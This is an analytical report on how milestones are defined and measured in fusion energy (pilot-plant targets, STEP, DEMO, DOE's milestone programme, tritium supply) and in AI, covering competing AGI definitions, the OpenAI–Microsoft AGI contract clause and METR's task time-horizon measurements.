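The National Academies' definition is inconsistent. The main conclusion sets a target of 50 MW of net power, but the targets for the individual phases are 50 MW of "peak electricity generation" and a Q_e above one. A plant that generated 51 MW and used 50 MW itself would meet the phase targets with only 1 MW left to sell. The National Academies presumably meant 50 MW of net power. The lower end of their range for heat is also too low to meet either requirement, since a turbine with 40% efficiency makes only 40 MW of electricity from 100 MW of heat.

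### STEP, DEMO and Europe's new strategy

Britain's planned plant is the Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production (STEP), on the site of a former coal-fired power station at West Burton in Nottinghamshire. World Nuclear News' *Bids invited for construction of UK prototype fusion plant* (2026) gives its main objective as "predictable net electricity greater than 100 MW", with operation due to begin by 2040. That is twice the American minimum. STEP must also make all its own tritium, whereas the National Academies would accept slightly less than full self-sufficiency in a pilot. The British objectives call for "predictable" output but do not specify how long the plant must run.

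Much of STEP has yet to be designed. In November 2026 UK Fusion Energy, the public body that will build the plant, was still looking for partners to develop the tritium-breeding blanket and the fuel cycle, in contracts worth £20 million each. It expects the work to start in April 2027, which leaves about 13 years to design, build and test systems that no fusion machine has used at this scale.

DEMO is the demonstration plant that Europe's fusion laboratories intend as ITER's successor. Its timing depends on ITER, which will not begin deuterium-tritium operation until 2039. If DEMO's designers wait for ITER to show a Q of 10, they cannot settle the design before the 2040s, and the plant will come well after STEP's target date. *Nuclear fusion* (Evroux, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, suggests that the technology might be ready for industrial use in the second half of the century.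 CATF, an environmental advocacy group, has urged the EU to abandon the "sequential, DEMO-focused roadmap" and develop the key technologies directly.

The European Commission moved in that direction on 2 December 2026. Its *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) proposes a magnetic pilot plant and a laser facility, which Europe would develop in parallel with ITER. The Commission expects interested member states to pay for them. According to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026), it wants both to be operating by the early 2030s but has yet to choose the sites. STEP has had a site since 2022 and is aiming for 2040, so the European date looks very optimistic for anything resembling a power station. The Commission describes the facilities as places to test and validate technology for later plants, which may be a less demanding goal than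 the American one.

The Commission has also changed its goal for 2034 from supplying fusion electricity to preparing for the first plants. Evroux quotes an earlier funding proposal in which the ambition was for Europe to be "the first to put Fusion on the grid by 2034". The new strategy promises an "enabling framework" of rules, funding and supply chains by 2034, so that companies can build the first plants.

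Some Asian programmes have nearer targets. Evroux reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences is aiming for net fusion gain and electricity generation by around 2030, and that South Korea wants a demonstration reactor by 2035.

### How the US milestone programme works

DOE's Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program pays private companies for progress towards a pilot plant, which DOE does not plan to build itself. NASA paid for early work on commercial rockets in the same way. Each company negotiates milestones with DOE and covers more than half the cost of the work. Independent experts check the results, and DOE pays only after verifying that the company met the milestone.

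DOE chose eight companies in May 2023, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The negotiations took until June 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fusion fired up?*. In January 2025, DOE (2025) announced the first technical milestones that companies had met:

- Focused Energy had modelled a high-gain target for laser fusion.
- Focused Energy had also shown that it could focus a beam of ions, which it might use to ignite compressed fuel.
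- Realta Fusion had modelled plasmas for a mirror machine, a straight magnetic bottle, in support of a design with a scientific gain of at least 5.
- Thea Energy had selected a family of plasma shapes for a stellarator, a relative of the tokamak with a twisted magnetic field.
- Thea Energy had also built and operated one of the superconducting magnet coils for it.

Three of these are calculations and two are tests of equipment. They bear on how a plasma might perform, but none required a company to produce one, and Realta's gain of 5 is for a machine that has not been built. This is reasonable for young companies with small awards, but it makes a met milestone in this programme a different kind of claim from NIF's measured target gain of 1.5.

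In the milestone closest to a power plant, all eight companies had to present a preconceptual design and a technology roadmap for a pilot plant by about late 2025. DOE approved the design from Xcimer, a laser fusion company, in June 2026. In October Xcimer finalised an agreement for up to $30.5 million more, as World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026) reports. The approval shows that DOE accepts the plan on paper. Xcimer still faces harder tasks, including testing full-scale subsystems and preparing to demonstrate an integrated plant.

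Most of the published sums are the maximum that could be paid. DOE committed $46 million to the eight companies for the first 18 months, but its announcement does not give the amount it had paid. DOE also says the companies had raised over $350 million in private money since their selection, and describes the programme as a catalyst. Some of that money would surely have come anyway. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone raised $863 million later in 2025, and its investors had reasons besides the programme to invest.

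Payment after independent review is a much better check than a press release. DOE's reviewers see the numbers, and a company that fails a milestone isn't paid for it. But the companies help to write their own tests, and the exact thresholds are usually confidential. An outsider can learn that Thea's coil passed, but not what the requirement was or by how much the coil exceeded it. Because each company has different milestones, the number of milestones met also doesn't show which company is closest to a working plant.

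### What gain does not measure

Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of "three equally important axes" along which fusion has to progress. The others are economics and social acceptance, which depend on matters such as materials, the fuel cycle, maintenance, safety and regulation. They add that most private companies have chosen approaches with weaker results so far than tokamaks or lasers because they expect those approaches to be cheaper or more socially acceptable. The design with the highest gain is therefore not necessarily the one most likely to become a power plant.

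A plant with 500 MW of fusion power would burn about 75 grams of tritium a day, or 28 kilograms in a year of continuous running. The National Academies put the world's commercially available stock at about 40 kilograms. Most of it comes from reactors in Ontario, which make about 2.5 kilograms a year, so a fusion plant has to breed its own. In phase 2, the pilot plant would have to make at least 0.9 tritium atoms for each one it burns. At 0.9, a 500 MW plant running continuously would still need 2.8 kilograms a year from outside, more than Ontario's reactors produce.

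Recycling the fuel is another problem. As little as 1% of the tritium injected into a plasma may fuse, in which case the plant would have to extract, purify and reinject about 7.5 kilograms every day. JET and TFTR had only about 100 grams each, and keeping track of even that was a burden.

Neutrons damage the walls by knocking atoms out of position and creating helium inside the metal. The National Academies want the pilot plant's structural materials to withstand 2 to 3 megawatt-years per square metre, the dose from 2 to 3 MW of neutrons passing through every square metre for a year. ITER's requirement is about 0.5 MW per square metre during a burn, so its walls would take four to six years of uninterrupted burning to receive that dose. The National Academies were fairly confident that the steel would last to about 5 megawatt-years per square metre, but less sure about the armour that faces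 the plasma.

At 500 MW of fusion power and a Q of 10, alpha particles and external heating together put 150 MW into the plasma, and all of it ends up on the reactor's inner surfaces. The armour on these surfaces has to carry the heat away while helium from the plasma bombards it. It should lose no more than a millimetre of thickness in a year at full power.

Owners of power stations expect them to run most of the time. The National Academies call for availability above 50% from the pilot plant in phase 2 and eventually above 85% from commercial plants. ITER's pulse cycle allows it to burn for only 22% of the time, even without breakdowns.

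Higher gain solves none of these problems, and more fusion power makes some of them worse by increasing tritium consumption and neutron damage. Helion's fuel, deuterium and helium-3, would reduce neutron damage and remove the need for a breeding blanket. But the National Academies estimated that the US stock of helium-3 would last a plant with 400 MW of fusion power only about a year.

### From one shot to several a second

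Laser fusion has the highest gains but is the furthest from the shot rate it needs. If NIF repeated its record 8.6-megajoule shot once a day, its fusion power would average about 100 watts, whereas Phase 1a of the American definition requires at least 100 million watts.

A plant would need bigger and more frequent shots. Suppose its laser delivers 2 megajoules of light at 10% efficiency, and its targets have a gain of 100. Each shot then releases 202 megajoules of heat, including the 2 megajoules of laser light, and a turbine turns 40% of that heat into 81 megajoules of electricity. The laser uses 20 megajoules of that for the next shot, leaving about 61 to sell. To deliver 50 MW, the plant must fire about 0.8 times a second. A commercial plant of 100 to 500 MW would need to fire roughly two to eight times a second.

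The National Academies require pulsed machines to operate at their planned repetition rate for the full three hours of phase 1b. In this example that means more than 8,000 successful shots in a row, which would take NIF over 20 years at one a day. Every shot destroys a target and leaves debris, which the plant has to clear before it can accurately place the next target. The 61 megajoules the plant gets from each target are about 17 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps a dollar or two. Each target has to cost less than that, but NIF's targets take months to prepare.

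Xcimer hopes to solve the laser's part of this problem by using gas lasers and two large beamlines instead of NIF's glass lasers and 192 beams. It began operating a prototype, Phoenix, in June 2026.

### Gain milestones and electricity dates

Programmes have rarely tied their dates for electricity to the gain they had achieved.

| When | Who gave the date | Highest gain at the time | Date for electricity |
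|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | National Academies | Q of 0.62 (JET, 1997) | US pilot plant operating between 2035 and 2040 |
| 2021 | Helion | None published | Net electricity from Polaris, possibly in 2024 |
| December 2022 | Livermore's director | Target gain of 1.5 (NIF) | Able to build a plant after a few decades of research |
| May 2023 | DOE | Target gain of 1.5 (NIF) | Pilot-scale demonstration within a decade |
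| January 2025 | DOE | Target gain of 2.4 (NIF) | Pilot plant operating by the mid-2030s, on the most ambitious plans |
| October 2026 | Xcimer | None of its own | Electricity on the grid in the mid-2030s |
| November 2026 | UK Fusion Energy | None of its own | STEP operating by 2040 |

Livermore had just achieved the first target gain above one when it gave one of the most distant dates in the table, while Helion gave the nearest without having published any gain. Livermore's director had no plant to promote, whereas a company has to offer investors a return within a reasonable time. Even so, ranking the programmes by date alone would have put them in nearly the opposite order to their measured results.

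DOE's own target dates have hardly come closer. In 2023 it linked its awards to President Biden's commitment to a pilot-scale demonstration "within a decade". Marshall (2026), in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, reports that the department's final strategy of June 2026 covers the infrastructure needed to commercialise fusion "within the next decade". After three years the department was still promising results in about ten, though this is not simply a delay, because commercialisation is a more ambitious goal than a pilot.

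### Delays from money, construction and physics

Missed dates do not always mean that the physics failed. ITER's four-year delay followed manufacturing faults and came before anyone had tested its plasma. SPARC was supposed to run in 2025, but Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying in August 2026 that it was "about 80% complete", so that delay also comes from construction.

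Limited funding has also slowed several programmes. Budget cuts closed TFTR, and cost led ITER's partners to choose a smaller machine. Congress authorised $415 million for the milestone programme through the 2027 financial year but had provided only $90 million by June 2024, according to the head of the Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, in E&E News's *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*. Marshall reports that the administration's 2027 budget would cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million, even as DOE published a strategy to speed up fusion development.

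NIF's longest delay, the ten years between its missed 2012 deadline and its first target gain above one, was due to physics, since the laser was already complete and firing. Construction delays explain why Helion's Polaris missed its first date, but not why it has since run for almost two years without a demonstration.

Delay also threatens the fuel supply of any plant that burns tritium. Half of any tritium stock decays every 12.3 years, so 40 kilograms lose about 2.2 kilograms in the first year, almost as much as Ontario's reactors make annually. The National Academies warned that the supply from those reactors becomes very uncertain after 2040, and gave this as a reason to build a pilot plant as soon as practical. If STEP or an American pilot plant is delayed far beyond 2040, its operators may struggle to find enough tritium to start it.

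## Artificial general intelligence as a contract term and a public claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. A meter at a power plant's gate could settle most arguments about fusion, but AGI has no equivalent measurement, and its definitions measure different things. OpenAI's definition concerns the paid work AI can do, Google DeepMind's ranks AI against skilled adults, and one from a group of academics adds up scores on tests of mental ability.

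For nearly seven years, AGI was also a term in a contract. From 2019, Microsoft would lose its rights to new technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, if OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies later changed the criteria for AGI and who would decide whether they had been met, and in April 2026 they published terms that do not mention AGI. A month earlier, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that AGI had already arrived.

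### Paid work, rank and test scores

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies now trying to build such systems. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition from the field of international security. The definition required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Researchers later adopted the term to identify a shared goal. Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told Fortune (2024) that the "G" was a signal to people who still wanted to build a thinking machine when most of the field was making specialised tools.

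OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this, someone would have to list the work people are paid for, decide how to weigh it, and show that AI does more than half of it better than people do. The charter neither explains how to do any of this nor names a judge.

Small changes in the definition's wording make a large difference to what qualifies. The "work" in OpenAI's definition includes plumbing and nursing, which a chatbot cannot do. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. This leaves out manual labour, and matching human performance is enough to meet it.

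Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same thing, was 2116. AI has advanced quickly since those surveys, so both dates may be too late, but the 69-year gap comes from how the researchers worded the question.

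Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead proposed a graded scale in a 2023 paper called "Levels of AGI". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists its six grades: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The scale grades narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces part of the scale, lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso and describes a general Virtuoso as "not yet achieved".

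DeepMind's researchers gave the leading language models of the time the grade Emerging. They thought the next grade, Competent, best matched what people had previously meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it. Meredith Ringel Morris, the paper's lead author, told Scientific American that people appreciate the definition because it is practical and empirical. It depends only on what a system can do, not how it does it.

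But the 2023 paper did not include a standard list of tasks, so whoever applies it has to choose them. Suppose a model ranks at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on half the tasks in a list and at the 20th on the other half. Its average rank is 57.5, above the median, but it is below the median on half the tasks. The grader has to supply a rule for deciding whether the model is Competent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google, calls the levels a first step and says that a lack of empirical grounding makes progress hard to communicate. It proposes a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

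Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors had already built a test of this kind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to at least match "a well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The test uses a standard psychological model of human intelligence to divide ability into ten parts worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
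|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This definition is the easiest of the three for outside researchers to check, because they can rerun the tests. The total still depends on what the original researchers chose to include. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 points on the first three abilities, which most resemble school exams, and 28 out of 70 on the other seven. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model could also reach 90% without being able to store anything it learns, although a person with that disability could hardly keep a job.

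### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones took the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against these and other definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks's battery and a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system picks up skills it has never practised. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive, because there was too little evidence about how much human labour AI could replace.

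Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. Its main result is still easy to accept. Outperforming an adult on "many" tasks is a much weaker condition than matching one on all of them, and the claim sounds strong only because it mentions a well-educated adult.

The evidence in that exercise dates from 2024 and 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. They would surely beat GPT-5's 57% on the battery, but could reach 100% only if they had learned to store long-term memories. The case for rating AI as Competent on DeepMind's scale is easier to make than it was in 2023, but it would need an agreed list of tasks. The charter's test is the hardest to apply. Researchers now measure how long a task AI can complete and how well it performs on samples of professional work, but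 these samples do not cover most of the economy.

### What declaring AGI would have changed

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The programmer Simon Willison traces the wording through the following years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). He writes that the clause would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

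OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been achieved, according to Fortune. OpenAI and Microsoft had financial reasons to prefer different definitions. OpenAI could free itself from its largest commercial obligation by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, would do best if nobody ever declared it. Fortune adds that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

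The public did not see the contract's definition of AGI until 2026, when the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a news item from The Verge, reports that the 36-page agreement of 2019 defined the term in almost the same words as the charter. A dispute worth billions of dollars could therefore have depended on what "most economically valuable work" means.

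A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly used a figure instead. The technology publication The Information described the undisclosed agreement in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Neither company announced this threshold, so the evidence for it is the press report.

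A profit threshold is a poor test of general intelligence. A limited but very popular product could pass it, and a general system could fail if competitors drove its price down to cost. The threshold resembles commercial breakeven in fusion, which depends on the market as well as the machine. It would also still have required someone to assess a forecast, because the systems reportedly only had to be able to generate the money.

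The $100 billion threshold made sense as a contract term because it prevented OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before OpenAI's systems could at least repay the early investors in full. OpenAI kept using the charter's definition in public throughout, so people who cite the figure as its real idea of AGI are reading too much into a clause that protected investors.

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, and this time OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Verification would also matter much less to Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft's exclusivity, OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods still depended on AGI, though the research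 access would end in 2030 at the latest.

The two companies described the terms slightly differently. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, and gave no final date. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that the revenue share and exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030". If Microsoft's version was right, verifying AGI could have ended those arrangements at most a few years early.

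The panel answered the complaint that OpenAI was judging its own work, but the summary did not name the panel's members, say who would choose them, or give a definition for them to apply. The US committee that defined laser ignition in 1997 had at least published its threshold before anyone built the laser. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it remained the same, but the statement did not include the definition.

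Two months later the question lost most of its importance. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took this to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the same. That is the natural reading, but it is inferred from a summary, because the companies did not publish the contract. Press coverage in July 2026 still gave the same terms.

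| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decides | What AGI would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (trial exhibit and press) | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| 2023 (press report only) | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| October 2025 (published summary) | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue share, access to research methods |
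| April 2026 (published summary) | None mentioned | Nobody | Nothing mentioned |

OpenAI has also made AGI less central to its public statements. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles Altman published that spring put less weight on AGI than the charter did and more on present concerns.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 and claimed to see "sparks" of AGI. As Aguilera Briones points out, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done. The two sides disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence, and no further test of the model could have settled the question.

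Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in March 2026, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026) reported the claim in a Fortune article, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, and contrasted it with recent research papers that had reached the opposite conclusion. Kahn also noted that no definition of AGI is universally accepted. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so Huang has an interest in how people judge the technology. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to ask which definition he had in mind and whether someone without such an interest would apply it the same way.

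The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think the question of whether AGI has been achieved matters less than people suppose. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they compare AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The first nuclear explosion was unmistakable, and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect that observers would disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and that its economic effects would take decades because businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore, in their view, be of very little use to governments and firms deciding what to do next.

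The original Microsoft contract is a weak counterexample because the immediate and expensive consequences of a declaration came from its terms rather than the technology, and the companies could remove them by signing a new contract. A better objection is that AI might speed up its own development, and capability could then rise so fast that slow adoption offers little reassurance. Even then, a system could reach the level of skill at AI research that mattered without meeting the charter's definition or scoring 100% on Hendrycks's battery.

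### Who is moving the bar?

People who think AI is close to general intelligence often complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Fortune in 2024 that people twenty years earlier would happily have accepted systems like GPT-4 as generally intelligent. He has a point. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for human in conversation. Many people treated that as the goal for decades, and few of them called it the wrong test until chatbots became good at it.

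Sceptics can reply that conversation was only ever a proxy. People assumed that a machine able to talk sensibly about anything could also remember last week's conversation and learn a new job, because a person who can do the first can do the others. GPT-5 wrote fluently but scored zero for storing memories. Replacing a proxy that proves unreliable is reasonable, but it becomes an evasion if the new requirement always appears after the machine has met the old one, so sceptics ought to say in advance what would change their minds. Hendrycks and colleagues did this by publishing a fixed set of tests and pass mark, and Chollet did it with his tests of learning.

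The opposite complaint is that companies loosen the definition of AGI so that they can announce success. DeepMind's scale gives this some support, because its first grade, "Emerging AGI", applies the label to ordinary chatbots, even though DeepMind reserved the usual meaning of the term for the next grade up. A claim based on "many" tasks also sets a lower standard than any of the older definitions.

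OpenAI, the company most often accused of this, has a mixed record. Its charter definition is demanding, and Willison found that it had not changed since at least March 2019, before the first Microsoft deal. The reported profit threshold replaced a test of ability with a test of earning power, but it made AGI harder for OpenAI to declare. The more telling change was that OpenAI stopped relying on the term in its contract and its principles just as its models were improving fast. That could be a sensible retreat from a vague word, but it also leaves fewer people with a reason to hold the company to its original definition.

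The earliest definitions are a useful check on both complaints. People who say that AGI has not arrived because AI still cannot take over every job in industry are applying the 1997 standard, not raising it. Passing difficult exams is a lower standard than the charter's, even if people might have accepted it as evidence of AGI twenty years ago.

### Comparisons with fusion

The few comparisons of AGI with fusion are mostly informal and concern difficulty or timing. The blog post *how do you build the everything machine?* (World of Weird Things, 2025) takes the old joke that fusion is always 20 years away and applies it to AGI. It argues that enthusiasts have treated an artificial mind as a matter of faith since the early 2000s, much as fusion's promoters underestimated or played down the difficulties.

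In the LessWrong discussion *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, one participant points out that hydrogen bombs achieved fusion about 70 years ago and that only controlled fusion is hard. AGI might not need such control to keep going once built, which would make it more like a bomb than a reactor, and easier to achieve. The discussion also includes the counterargument that stars have sustained fusion for billions of years, while nobody has observed AGI in nature. The bomb comparison is the reverse of Kapoor and Narayanan's, and the disagreement is about whether AGI would set off rapid change by itself.

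None of these writers compares the definition of AGI with the definitions of breakeven or ignition. The prediction market *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* comes closest, though unintentionally, by having traders bet on which technology will arrive first. The criterion for fusion is a reactor that has run continuously for at least 24 hours at engineering breakeven, written as Q_E ≥ 1. Engineering gain has two definitions, and a value of one means breakeven under only one of them, but a trader can resolve the ambiguity with one line of arithmetic. The criterion for AGI is a system that can learn and solve problems "much like a human being", with no test, duration or judge specified. The traders' odds, 56% for AGI at one point, therefore combine a forecast about technology with a guess about what the person settling the bet will accept as AGI.

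## AI capability milestones and the work they measure

AI companies and outside evaluators usually report progress with narrower measures than AGI, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete or the share of a company's work that AI does. In November 2026, the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August.

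AI is already in wide productive use, well beyond programming. According to OpenAI, the average lawyer or recruiter on its staff now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, an agent that carries out whole tasks, rather than with a chatbot. It is less clear how much time people save once you subtract the time they spend writing instructions, checking results and correcting mistakes. Time horizons and shares of work both leave out that effort, and few controlled experiments have measured it.

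### Timing tasks on people

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original method, which used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a particular type of file from a list, take seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

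For most of the tasks, they timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

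p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so p is 50% when t equals h, the model's time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter. If the ratio is five, the same curve gives these figures for a model with a horizon of 27 hours:

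| Chance of success | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The ratio comes from the models of early 2025, and the last row extrapolates the curve well beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% reliability would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The table still shows how much the choice of 50% affects the headline figure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that models would need 14 months to do at 80% reliability what they could then do at 50%. At the pace of late 2026, a fivefold improvement would take about eight months.

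The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can differ widely. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at such tasks would therefore raise its success rate from about half to at most two thirds.

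### What a time horizon leaves out

This measure counts a pass from an automatic scorer as its output and has no input. The human hours describe how hard the task is. They do not measure the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the person's, or its computing cost. They also exclude the work of turning a problem into a self-contained task with clear instructions.

METR timed people who were new to each task. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, one that took a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who already knew the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

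Passing an automated test is also a lower standard than producing work that others will accept. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems.

### How firm the 27 hours are

By early 2026, METR's original tasks were becoming too easy to measure the models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were that long, and the human times for the longest tasks were more often guesses than those for shorter ones. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

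*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the new pace, models would reach it around September 2027.

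The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any statistical choice.

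For AI, too, the same proportional increase in task length is not always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for the models. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This makes some of the progress up to early 2025 look faster than it was. Recent figures are less affected, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

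### Anthropic's 90% and 26%

Anthropic's two figures differ mainly because they count different work. The figure for code is a share of the code that the company's staff and models contributed. It comes from a securities filing, which Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The 26% is a share of all the company's AI research and development, which also includes choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. It comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

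"Led" is also a stricter condition than "wrote". If an engineer decides that a program needs a new feature and reviews the 200 lines Claude writes for it, Claude wrote all of the code but the engineer led the work.

The 26% is harder to check because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading each piece of work. A different understanding of "leading" could change the figure a lot. The rise from under 1% in February is more informative, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout. People supervised Claude even when it led the work.

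Neither share directly measures time saved. An engineer who spends 30% of the week writing code and hands over 90% of that saves at most 27% of the week, minus the time spent on instructions and review. AI also writes code that nobody would otherwise have written. According to the filing, daily code per engineer is over 45 times the 2024 level, which would raise Claude's share even if people wrote as much as before. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred from an earlier report of an eightfold rise in merged code that AI had plausibly made each researcher a little more than twice as productive.

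### Agent workdays and faster research

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, a figure that people easily mistook for a measure of output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, presented it as agents doing three days' work for each day by a researcher. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that it measures running time, which an agent can also spend on a failed experiment. OpenAI had cautioned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such metrics. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), listed agent use under "inputs".

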